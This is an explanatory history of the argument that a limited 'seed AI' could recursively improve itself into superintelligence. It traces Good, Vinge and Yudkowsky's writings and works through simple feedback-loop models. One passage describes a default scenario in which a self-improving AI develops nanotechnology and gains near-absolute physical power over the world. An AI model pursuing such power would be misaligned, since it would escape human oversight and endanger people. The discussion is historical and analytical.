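# Self-Improving AI as a Route to Superintelligence: The Threshold Argument of 1998–2002 and Its Later Development

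## Background: the intelligence explosion before 1998

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which in turn design still better ones. Its supposed end point is a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence, turned the idea into a proposal for building a superintelligence. On his account, programmers only have to write a "seed AI", a program of limited ability that understands its own source code well enough to keep improving it until it becomes superintelligent, so they don't have to design the superintelligence themselves.

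Whether self-improving AI could lead to superintelligence depends largely on how capable a program must be before its improvements to itself keep making further improvements possible. For almost thirty years, people have argued about where this self-improvement threshold lies. Parts of the argument are older, and Yudkowsky's first version, from 1996, was about the speed of computer chips rather than the threshold.

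### Source code, compilers and hardware

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read and edit. A processor runs only machine code, which consists of long sequences of very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or storing the result. A program called a compiler translates source code into machine code. A compiler has source code of its own, so a programmer can use a compiler to compile itself. In this ordinary sense, programs have worked on programs, including themselves, for decades. But a compiler does not take a program's purpose into account, and it mostly keeps the programmer's choice of method, whether good or bad.

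That method is the algorithm. Suppose a computer has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. Checking from the top takes half a million comparisons on average. Checking the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating takes about twenty. A computer ten times as fast would finish the slow search in a tenth of the time, while the better algorithm needs about 25,000 times fewer steps. Similarly, if a mind can run as a program, a faster chip would run the same mind faster, while different source code might produce a better one.

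In the 1990s, hardware followed a famous trend, Moore's law, which is popularly and loosely stated as computing power doubling every eighteen months to two years. There was no comparable trend for software.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good had worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He presented his ideas on machine intelligence in talks in 1962 and 1963, then published them in a long paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

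This argument has a small gap, because a machine that designs better machines than people do may not be able to design one better than itself. The gap closes if people designed the first such machine. That machine is itself an example of what people can design, so it can design a better one.

Good concluded that once people had built an ultraintelligent machine, they would never need to invent anything else, as long as it was docile enough to explain how they could control it. He also claimed that human survival depends on building such a machine early, a line included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He thought it more likely than not that one would arrive within the twentieth century. That prediction turned out wrong, but his reasoning does not depend on the date.

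Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that already surpasses every human at everything, so people have to build that machine first. He thought this would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he devoted much of the paper to a theory of how the brain physically stores meaning and memory. This is direct construction, in which human designers work out the superintelligent system themselves, the work that a seed AI is supposed to spare them.

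### Vinge's singularity, and hard and soft takeoff

Vernor Vinge, a mathematics professor at San Diego State University and prize-winning science fiction writer, brought Good's idea to a wide audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good at length and predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He called the creation of such intelligence the Singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of the future stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes to it: AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

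Vinge started from a less capable machine than Good did, one that is the equal of a human. If people can make such a machine, he wrote, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly 2010), a repost of a mid-1990s *Wired* interview, he called this "only a small leap". He did not argue for the leap in any detail, but he did argue, by analogy with evolution, that events after it would move quickly. Natural selection is slow because it tests every change out in the world, whereas humans can run "what if" simulations in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations faster still should bring another jump of that kind, and since they can also work on making more intelligent minds, each step should take less time than the last.

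Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind running faster. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind, which speed alone may never produce. He asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

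Vinge, who is usually associated with the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff", used them in a 1998 message to an online discussion but not in his 1993 essay. The message, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998), divided the future into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He defined the two takeoffs most plainly in a lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). A soft takeoff, he explained, takes years, and people might disagree even afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning signs. Later writers mostly use "fast" and "slow" instead of "hard" and "soft".

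In the 1998 message, Vinge wrote that the AI route had a high possibility of leading to a hard takeoff. He also ranked the outcomes by how he would bet, though he called betting on them foolish. His first bet was a very hard takeoff arising from large numbers of small networked devices rather than from a single AI project. His second was that there would be no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of large software, a problem that faster hardware would not solve. The second bet is striking because Vinge was the singularity's best-known advocate.

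### The speed argument of 1996

Much of the early argument about the intelligence explosion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which drew programmers, scientists and a few economists. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky was seventeen when he began arguing for the idea of the singularity on the list in November 1996.

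Yudkowsky argued with Robin Hanson, among others, who was then at Caltech and later became a professor of economics. Hanson had pointed out that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each further step. He thought nobody knew enough to rule this out. Yudkowsky answered in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that "recursive Moore's Law" was enough and that smartness did not have to be involved.

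A day or so later, in a post headed *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", to get to the Singularity as fast as possible. A commenter on the LessWrong post *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find no text earlier than a revision from 2000, so the original wording is uncertain. The argument is certainly from 1996, because the mailing list preserves it.

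The essay opens with three versions of one claim, quoted in Papworth's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (2005). The first is Moore's law, that computing speed doubles every two years. In the second, it doubles every two years of work. This adds a cause, since on this view chips improve because researchers work on them, not because time passes. In the third, it doubles every two *subjective* years of work, which measures the time as researchers experience it. This makes no difference as long as the researchers are human.

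If the chip designers are instead AIs of human ability that run on the chips they design, the first doubling still takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do two years' work in one calendar year, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months.

| Researchers' speed (human = 1) | Work needed for the next doubling | Calendar time it takes | Total time elapsed |
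|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 subjective years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2 subjective years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 4 | 2 subjective years | 6 months | 3.5 years |
| 8 | 2 subjective years | 3 months | 3.75 years |
| 16 | 2 subjective years | 1.5 months | 3.875 years |

The calendar times form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which has infinitely many terms but adds up to 4. So computing power "goes to infinity" four years after the AIs doing the research reach human equivalence. Yudkowsky remarked that mathematicians call such a point a singularity.

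No physical computer is infinitely fast, so the series has to break down somewhere. Well before that point, the AIs would complete ten doublings, a speed-up of about a thousand, in just under four years, compared with twenty years for human researchers.

Hanson (1996) replied in the same thread that computer power is not smartness, and that somebody would have to argue for a doubling every two subjective years instead of just stating it. Another subscriber in the thread answered the first objection by saying that the scenario *begins* with computers of roughly human intelligence, and from there speed is enough. That is a fair defence, but it means the argument assumes human-level AI without explaining how to achieve it.

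The assumption about subjective years is harder to defend. Suppose the first doubling takes two years, and six months of every doubling goes into building factories and making chips, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. The doublings then take 24 months, 15 months, 10.5 months and so on, never dropping below six months. Progress would still be very fast by normal standards, but computing speed would not reach infinity in four years or at any other date.

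Hanson's original worry also applies to chips, which can get harder to design just as minds can get harder to improve. If each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before, the total time is still finite, but it is eight years instead of four. If each takes twice the work, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and every doubling takes two years. Yudkowsky's claim that recursive Moore's law would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up" is therefore too strong.

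Eugene Leitl, another regular on the list, disputed the trend itself. He argued in the same thread that hardware was already close to saturation, with memory bandwidth hardly rising and the physical limits of chip-making ahead (Leitl, 1996). He was wrong about the timing, since computers kept getting much faster for decades. Still, the series needs the trend to hold forever, and past doublings do not guarantee that.

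Yudkowsky conceded most of this within two years. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument, and that he no longer thought it plausible as an actual scenario. He saw no justification for assuming an endless run of doublings, or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of the researchers they replaced. His main objection was that the passage left out any increase in intelligence as opposed to "mere speed", and he counted this omission as a reason to call the projection pessimistic.

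The important omission in the 1996 scenario is that nobody edits the AI's source code. At the end of the four years, the researcher is the same mind running on a vastly faster chip, which is only what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

### From the mailing list to an institute

In September 1998 the list held its most organised debate on the subject. Hanson had invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's concept. Thirteen commented, though Good was not among them. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Vinge replied to them and that two weeks of open discussion followed. Yudkowsky was one of the thirteen and by far the most committed. Hanson (1998) wrote in the thread *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend the step from human-level to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky objected that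 he was hardly alone and named the roboticist Hans Moravec and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler as allies. Hanson asked why, if so many people agreed, he could find no coherent analysis that had been through editorial review.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long online document, proposed an institution devoted to bringing the Singularity about. Yudkowsky co-founded it in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By then Moore's law was no longer central to his thinking. Years later he wrote on his website that the kind of singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's law, and traced it instead to Good's idea that a sufficiently smart AI rewrites itself and so becomes better at rewriting itself.

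Good's argument leaves open how capable the first machine has to be. He defines it as a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one of those abilities, designing machines. A machine with that ability and none in poetry or law would also set off the explosion. Vinge and the speed argument both start with a machine equal to a human, and neither gives a reason why a less capable one would fail. If skill at improving programs drives the process, a program far below human level in most other respects might be able to start it, and programmers might manage to write such a program much sooner than a full artificial mind.

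## The argument and its first statements, 1998 to 2002

Between 1998 and 2002 Yudkowsky turned this possibility into an argument. He never numbered its premises, and he left the pieces in several web documents and mailing-list posts, but put together they come to this:

1. Some limited level of ability, below a human's in most respects, is enough for a program to go on redesigning itself, with each round of changes making the next round possible.
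2. Human programmers can build a program with that level of ability.
3. From then on improvement continues without the programmers, and it doesn't stop until the program is superintelligent.
4. So nobody has to construct a superintelligence directly.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a limited ability is enough. If the required level were far above human ability, programmers would have to build a superhuman designer themselves before self-improvement took off. That is where Good started, so they would have saved no work. A lower threshold makes the seed easier to write, but it also makes it less plausible that the seed will improve itself very far. For example, a program that removes wasted steps from its own code is easy to write, but nobody expects it to become superintelligent.

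Good's reasoning doesn't show that a seed AI can improve itself, because it requires a first machine that designs better than the people who made it. A seed AI starts out as a worse designer than its programmers, and their success in writing it is no evidence that it can write anything better than itself. Whether it can begin to improve itself depends on facts about programs and how hard they are to improve.

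The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall pointed out that if people can eventually build an AI that equals them, that AI can eventually build another of the same level, but it doesn't follow that either can improve itself without limit. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, thought it would be chauvinism to say that people can program an AI up to human level but that this AI could never learn to improve its own source code, a programming problem that people had already solved. He is probably right, but this only shows that the AI could make some improvements, and Hall's worry is that it might run out of them.

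The claim that improvement continues without the programmers is partly true by definition, because a program is past the self-improvement threshold when it keeps improving without them. How far the improvement goes is a separate question. A program could improve itself unaided for a year and then level off at the ability of a competent engineer, which is short of superintelligence.

### How the wording changed

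The argument took shape during the September 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity. Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would lead straight to anything drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky began listing the properties of a self-improving AI that bore on the question, then decided the list needed its own page. He announced the result, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in *SITE*, a post of 7 September (Yudkowsky 1998). It was about half finished and already 210 kilobytes, the length of a short book. One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs".

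A companion page, *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), contains the earliest version of the claim about limited ability. It describes the basic hypothesis of seed AI as the existence of a "Transcend Point", where each gain in intelligence lets the program improve its own code enough to produce another gain at least as large, or simply large enough to keep the process going. Yudkowsky guessed that a program would reach this point when it understood its own architecture, meaning how its parts fit together and what they are for. He also guessed that this would be the last serious bottleneck, though he attached "no great force" to that second guess.

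Yudkowsky gave a short definition of seed AI in November 1999, while arguing with another subscriber, Rob Harris, who had called talk of seed AI as a future enemy of humanity "crap". He replied that a seed AI understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again. He said this would stop either at the limit of the available hardware or at the level of intelligence needed to create nanotechnology, by which he meant manufacturing at the scale of molecules. At that second point, the AI could presumably make better hardware for itself.

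That definition leaves out how intelligent the program has to be at the start. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky specified "initially dumber than human". He still thought the seed would take a great deal of brilliant original coding. He considered a true mind too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted volunteers and eventually a whole industry to share the work. After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note saying that a private team might manage it with fewer resources. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI and referred readers to the new version of his own design document. He had no working program, so his much lower estimate of the difficulty rested on theory alone.

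The new version had appeared that May, and Yudkowsky (2000) announced it in another post headed *SITE*, writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." The document still had its old title in April 2001, when Yudkowsky (2001) reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* that a supplement on making such an AI benevolent had grown to twice the length of everything else. By June the main document was called "General Intelligence and Seed AI", and it contained the boldest statement of the shortcut, that programmers need only build something that can improve itself, not a vast intelligence.

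The supplement grew into a nearly book-length work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). Its default scenario is a single seed AI that becomes superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology, which puts nearly absolute physical power over the world within its reach. Yudkowsky treated whether the AI would use that power as a separate question. The four-step argument stops at superintelligence, and extending it to physical power requires additional claims about hardware and manufacturing.

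*Levels of Organization*, the most careful of these texts, dates from 2002 but came out only in 2007, in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a collection edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. In the paper, Yudkowsky defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The Singularity Institute used the same words to describe its own work in a notice from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit.

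The 2002 definition depends on what a program's designers intend, so a program that did not understand its own code could be a seed AI from its first day, which the 1999 definition had ruled out. Somebody could therefore build a seed AI in the 2002 sense that was nowhere near the threshold. Yudkowsky used a separate term, "open-ended self-improvement", for what happens beyond the threshold. Progress can then continue without human programmers, because by the time the AI has made all the improvements it can see, those improvements will have made it intelligent enough to see new ones.

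### Who coined the term, and who had the idea

In November 1999 Yudkowsky told Harris that he had invented the term "seed AI". Harris answered that he had seen a philosophy list discussing it about eight months earlier, apparently as another name for artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software. Yudkowsky said that his own use was older, but that the artificial-life people might have reinvented the term with a different meaning. The term is almost certainly his. The discussion Harris remembered would have taken place around March 1999, half a year after "Coding a Transhuman AI". In June 1999 a subscriber to the Extropians list started a thread headed "Eliezer's Seed AI concept", so people there already thought of it as his. The later entry on the forum LessWrong also credits him.

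The idea behind the argument has several older sources. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. This program would start with limited abilities, but it would improve mainly by learning from its teachers. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement among its topics. The idea of a loop of repeated redesign comes from I. J. Good.

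In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for useful rules of thumb and could alter its own rules, including the ones it used for finding rules. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called it the best existing example of a seed AI, so by his own account seed AI existed before the term did. His contribution was to combine three features. A seed AI starts below human level, as Turing's child does, it improves by redesigning itself, as Good's machines do, and its programmers can stop working partway through. Some readers have offered Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* as a precedent because its artificial gods grow from designed seeds, but it was not published until 2000.

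### Other ways to get there

| Route | What the programmers supply | What does the improving | Does the improver itself get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct construction | The finished design of a superintelligence | Human designers | Only as people learn |
| Hand-entered knowledge | Very many facts and rules | People typing in more | Only as people learn |
| Brute-force evolution | A population of programs and a test to score them | Random change and selection | No |
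| Seed AI | A limited program that can redesign itself | At first the programmers, later the program | Yes |

Building a seed AI requires people to understand only the first version, unlike building a superintelligence directly. An early version of LessWrong's *Seed AI* draws a similar contrast with most research on general AI, which tries to build a mind with human-equivalent intelligence from the start. The drawback of the seed approach is that the programmers end up with a system they did not design and may not understand, which is why Yudkowsky wrote at such length about goals that survive repeated rewriting.

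After Eurisko, Lenat started Cyc, the best-known attempt to enter knowledge by hand. The project aimed to store common sense in a computer as a huge set of logical statements. Lenat's plan also had a threshold, because he expected that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. In the September 1998 debate, Yudkowsky judged that Cyc had failed all its major goals. He thought Lenat had a major success with one big insight and then failed with many smaller ones. Yudkowsky's deeper objection, in *Levels of Organization*, is that a symbol called "hamburger" gives a program no knowledge of hamburgers. The program can only recognise the word when somebody types it. If that is right, adding statements never brings such a program nearer to a threshold.

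Evolution by brute force has a better record, since it produced human beings. Yudkowsky described it as trial and error without any intelligence, because its changes are random and cannot be planned together. His example is the genetic code, in which 64 three-letter DNA words stand for only 20 protein building blocks and a stop signal. In principle, evolution could reassign a spare word to a new building block, making new kinds of protein possible. But this would also change every existing protein whose gene uses that word, almost certainly killing the organism unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A programmer would change the word everywhere at once.

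The other difference, shown in the table's last column, is whether a process improves its own optimiser. In 1998 Yudkowsky described evolution working on humans as A optimised by B, and a seed AI as C optimised by C. In 2002 he called the first kind of process weakly self-improving. Human culture is another example, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge while the brains doing the work stay much the same. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving, because it would improve the system that makes the improvements.

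Yudkowsky also used evolution to warn against setting the threshold too high, since a process with no intelligence eventually produced general intelligence. But evolution took an immense amount of time and was never a self-improving program, so its success doesn't show how capable such a program has to be. No other natural process shows this either because, as he conceded, fully recursive self-improvement had no counterpart in any known process.

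The comparison leaves out training very large neural networks on data, the route that later worked best. In 2002 Yudkowsky counted neural networks among AI's standard tools, which he thought might help in the early stages of a project but could not substitute for a mind.

### Four abilities that are easy to confuse

A program can improve itself while still far below the threshold. For example, a compiler that makes programs run faster can compile its own source code to produce a faster compiler. If the faster compiler then compiles the same source code, it applies the same rules to the same text and produces an exact copy of itself, so the improvement stops after one round. Yudkowsky placed this case at the bottom of the scale, where a program has a fixed set of routines and can improve no further once it has applied them everywhere.

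To sustain improvement unaided, a program has to keep finding new improvements after it has used up the obvious ones. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "hard takeoff" to mean that an AI has begun a climb that needs no significant further human input and does not halt until it is well past human intelligence. The term does not refer to the moment when an AI begins modifying its own code. Vinge had defined a hard takeoff by its speed, but Yudkowsky's definition sets no time limit, so a ten-year climb would count if it needed no significant human help.

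Matching human ability is also different from being able to sustain self-improvement. No human has rewritten their own brain, and an AI of human ability might get stuck in the same way. A less able AI might sustain its own improvement because it is unusually good with code. In the same post, Yudkowsky thought takeoff would likely come after an AI had a human kind of intelligence but well before it had a human amount of it. He was candid about how little evidence he had for this. He wrote that he knew how to do many things that *should* be sufficient for a takeoff but did not know which were necessary, and he worried that a takeoff might begin before anyone expected it. The four-step argument requires only sufficient conditions, but he had not tested whether any of these things were sufficient.

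Finally, an AI might take over the project, in the sense that it does more of the development than its programmers do. This is different from passing the threshold, and either can happen without the other. Suppose an AI finds nine out of ten improvements to its own code but gets stuck whenever its programmers stop working, because the tenth improvement, which they find, is the one that makes further improvements possible. It has taken over most of the work without passing the threshold. An AI that finds only one improvement a month while its programmers find fifty has passed the threshold if each of its improvements leads to another, even though it has contributed very little to the project so far.

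In 2002, Yudkowsky used separate scales for these things. His scale for who does the work ended at the stage where the AI and the programmers make the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers still do it better or have more time for it. He at first left out the obvious next stages, in which the AI matches and then surpasses the programmers, remarking that AI researchers generally treated the subject as taboo.

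### What remains of the shortcut

In *Levels of Organization*, Yudkowsky warned that programmers get self-improvement only after they have built a seed AI, and that it is "not a cheap way" to build one, which seems to take away much of the argument's appeal. Nobody can start with an unintelligent program, switch on self-improvement and wait. In the early stages, the programmers would make nearly all of the progress. The AI would understand only small pieces of itself, and could improve them only where the programmers had given it a simple measure of success. Most of the paper is therefore about how to build a general intelligence, and Yudkowsky called getting even a weak one to work "a heroic feat in itself".

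This counts against the most tempting version of the argument, in which programmers write a system that is good at improving code and little else. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might be unnecessary in theory, since evolution had managed without it, and *Creating Friendly AI* had advised designers to plan for that possibility as a safety precaution. He also found the possibility disturbing, because he saw no way to give such a narrow system anything like human morals. But in 2002 he recommended aiming for general intelligence first.

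So the seed now saves only the work of getting from a weak general intelligence to a superintelligence, not the work of building the weak one. How much it saves depends on how hard each stage is. If people would need fifty years to build the weak one and another fifty to raise it to superintelligence by hand, self-improvement could save up to half the work. If the split is ninety-five years and five, it saves very little. A third possibility is more favourable to Yudkowsky. People may not be intelligent enough to design a superintelligence by hand in any number of years, in which case a self-improving program might be the only way to get one, however hard the seed is to build.

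None of this establishes where between the weak general intelligence and the superintelligence the programmers could stop. They would be nearly finished after building the weak general intelligence if the threshold were just above it, but would still have to do most of the remaining work themselves if the threshold were well above human level. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that "we have no idea" where the threshold is, or how fast progress would be after it.

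## The feedback loop and when it sustains itself

Yudkowsky could not say where the threshold was, but he described the process in which it would occur. In *Singularity Analysis*, the 1998 companion page to his seed AI design, he reduced a self-improving program to three quantities. Power is the computing hardware the program can use, efficiency is how much intelligence the software gets from that hardware, and intelligence is the result. He gave no units and almost no numbers, but the description is definite enough to work out what would keep such a program improving and what would stop it.

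### Power, efficiency and intelligence

Power and efficiency together determine how intelligent a program is. A program is more capable when it runs on a more powerful computer or uses better algorithms. Intelligence also increases efficiency, because a more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code. For example, a program that finds a better way to search its memory becomes slightly more intelligent on the same hardware. It may then notice an improvement it had overlooked, and making that improvement would raise its intelligence a little further.

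Power stays outside this loop at first, since a program can rewrite its code but cannot change its hardware. Yudkowsky treated power as constant in the short term, or at least capped, even if the cap was the entire internet. Moore's law would raise the cap over months, but the cap would rise sharply only when the AI became intelligent enough to advance hardware technology.

A program reaches what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck when extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency. Its gains then shrink until it stops improving, as Hanson suspected might happen to minds in general. Yudkowsky thought a program could get through some bottlenecks by trading speed for power, for example by searching ten times as widely for improvements while running at a tenth of the speed. He doubted this would work if the obstacle lay deep in the program's architecture.

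At the "Transcend Point", the loop sustains itself on the hardware the program already has. Yudkowsky assumed that this would carry the program to a "Singularity Point", where each gain in intelligence brings more power as well as more efficiency, because the AI is improving its own hardware. He left open whether the process would go on forever, reach infinity in a finite time, or die out at some level unimaginably far above human intelligence. If it died out at a lower level, he wrote, the Singularity Point should be called the "Inflexion Point" instead.

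Hardware matters even before the Singularity Point. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence might write a self-improving program for a Mac Plus, a 1980s home computer, but that no human or seed AI was likely to do so. The Transcend Point therefore almost certainly requires some minimum amount of computing power. He also thought that a program's spare computing power would affect how far it jumped after reaching that point.

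In one case, the programmers' code is so inefficient that even a crude seed needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. Once the seed has made itself as efficient as a brain, its old level of intelligence takes up only 1% of its hardware, and it can use the other 99% to become more intelligent. In the other case, the programmers write code that is more efficient than the brain, and the seed reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's computing power. This seed has no spare hardware and may be no better at optimising than its creators. It could stay at the same level for years while the available computing power doubles two or three times, though Yudkowsky guessed that this would last ten years at most.

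In this model, the worse-written seed program makes the bigger jump because clumsy code leaves more waste to remove. But the program has to be able to remove that waste, and one that needs a hundred brains' worth of hardware to be barely conscious may not be a good programmer. Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck followed by a sudden "snap" upwards, not a steady rise.

### Gain per round

The numbers below illustrate the model but are not Yudkowsky's. Suppose that a program has an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and that its first improvement to itself adds 10. Each improvement makes possible another that is *g* times as large, where *g* is the gain per round. If *g* is 0.5, the improvement of 10 makes possible one of 5, which makes possible one of 2.5, and so on.

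This number combines two conversions. If 10 extra points of intelligence let the program make its code 4% more efficient, and 4% more efficiency adds 8 points on the same hardware, then *g* is 0.8. A program might stall because it can't find better code, or because the better code it finds hardly makes it more intelligent.

If *g* stays constant and below 1, the improvements add up to 10/(1 − *g*). If *g* is 1 or above, the total has no limit.

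| Gain per round | Intelligence after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | Halts at 120 |
| 0.9 | 165 | 199 | Halts at 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 600 | Adds 10 a round without end |
| 1.1 | 259 | 11,739 | Grows by 10% a round without end |

The Transcend Point corresponds to a gain per round of 1. A program with a gain of 0.99 still reaches 1,100 before it halts, and one with a gain of 0.999 reaches 10,100. If 1,000 counts as superintelligent on this scale, both programs become superintelligent without sustaining their own improvement. A program with a gain of exactly 1 does sustain its improvement, and reaches 1,000 after 90 rounds.

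The gain also has to stay high. Suppose it is 1.1 for the first ten rounds and then drops to 0.5, perhaps because the program has found all the large improvements. The program reaches 259 by the tenth round, then levels off at 283. Yudkowsky's hypothesis therefore requires that a Transcend Point exist and that the loop keep sustaining itself from there to superintelligence. He assumed the second condition.

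If each improvement is smaller than the one before, the process must halt when *g* is constant, but it can continue when *g* changes. Suppose that round *n* adds 10/*n*, so the improvements are 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on. Their total grows without limit, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses this fact in its analysis of self-improving AI. If round *n* adds 10/*n*² instead, the improvements are 10, 2.5, 1.11 and so on. They add up to only about 16.4, so the program never gets past 117.

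In both series the gain per round is always below 1 but rises towards 1, and the speed of that rise is what matters. Yudkowsky's definition of the Transcend Point allows for this, because it requires only that the increments sustain the reaction. But growth without limit can be very slow. With steps of 10/*n*, the program needs more than 12,000 rounds to get from 100 to 200, and about 270 million to get to 300.

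### Progress as a function of ability

Yudkowsky offered an equation for the loop in September 1998, during the mailing-list debate on Vinge's singularity. Hanson had argued that history showed sudden changes in growth rates but no sudden jumps in level. Yudkowsky replied that human history was a poor guide because progress in a self-improving AI has a different mathematical form, y′ = P(y), where y is the AI's ability, y′ is the speed at which it rises, and P is whatever rule turns ability into progress. He wrote that the speed at which human intelligence rose depended instead on evolution, which did not improve as humans became more intelligent.

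A decade later the two men held a longer debate on Hanson's blog. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects it as a book. In the debate, Yudkowsky explained the equation using the example of a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received is $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner uses the interest to buy more bonds, the next year's interest depends on the total so far, and the total grows exponentially.

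Exponential growth is only one possibility, because everything depends on the rule P.

| Speed of progress, P(y) | How ability grows |
|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/y | More and more slowly, but without limit |
| Constant | By the same amount each year |
| Proportional to √y | Faster and faster, but more slowly than an exponential |
| Proportional to y | Exponentially |
| Proportional to y² | To infinity at a finite date |

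The equation alone therefore doesn't predict an explosion, or even acceleration, and Yudkowsky didn't claim that it did. He wrote that he would bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would *not* follow it, and called it an analogy that showed the flaws in other analogies. He based his forecast on thinking through his own design, where he expected progress to stick at particular places, such as the program's understanding of its own architecture. A smooth curve in one variable can't represent these sticking points, because two programs could have the same overall ability while only one understood how it worked, and they would improve at very different speeds.

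The equation is only a partial reply to Hanson. It gives a reason not to extrapolate from processes that lack the feedback loop, but no reason to expect the process with the loop to be faster. Nick Bostrom's later equation at least has a separate term for how hard the system is to improve.

In 2008 Yudkowsky still thought that nobody could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations, but he argued from their general form that the loop should "either flatline or blow up". His examples of flatlining were a compiler that compiles itself, which gets a single boost in speed, and Lenat's Eurisko, which improved some of its rules for finding rules, used those to make a few more changes, and then stalled. He thought that any outcome in between would require returns to diminish in exactly the right way.

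The table above suggests that the keyhole is wider than that. As Ord notes, if progress is proportional to y raised to some power, every power between 0 and 1, not only the square root, gives growth that speeds up without becoming exponential. Even exponential growth isn't a blow-up if the rate is low enough, as with savings that earn 2% interest.

### When is it a loop at all?

Almost any useful technology helps people make more technology, so it isn't obvious what counts as self-improvement. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky described a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. After learning about compound interest, the friend buys one $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays each year, and announces that he is now benefiting from recursion. His earnings rise to $100,500 a year and stay at that level.

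Yudkowsky tests for a feedback loop by imagining an addition to the output from outside and asking whether the process speeds up. An unexpected $10,000 raises the friend's future income if he habitually invests half of whatever he receives, but not if he spends it. Investing 0.1% would also pass the test, but the loop would be so weak that it would take a very long time to matter.

Yudkowsky applied the test to computer chips because a commenter kept pointing out that chip engineers already use computers. He imagined giving Intel's engineers in 2008 computers from 2018, sealed so that they could not copy the designs, and guessed that the doubling time would fall from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen. But if the engineers themselves were software running on the chips, as in his 1996 scenario, chips six doublings ahead would make them work 64 times as fast. He admitted that he didn't work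 at Intel, and one reader objected that engineers could not even simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old machines. The reader may have been right about Intel, but the test is still a good one because it separates using a tool from being improved by it and makes the strength of a loop measurable in principle.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

The same difference underlies Yudkowsky's 2002 distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In a weakly self-improving process such as human culture, the content grows while the improver stays much the same, whereas in a strongly self-improving one the improver changes too. Culture would be strongly self-improving if learning chemistry rewired a chemist's brain to be better at learning everything.

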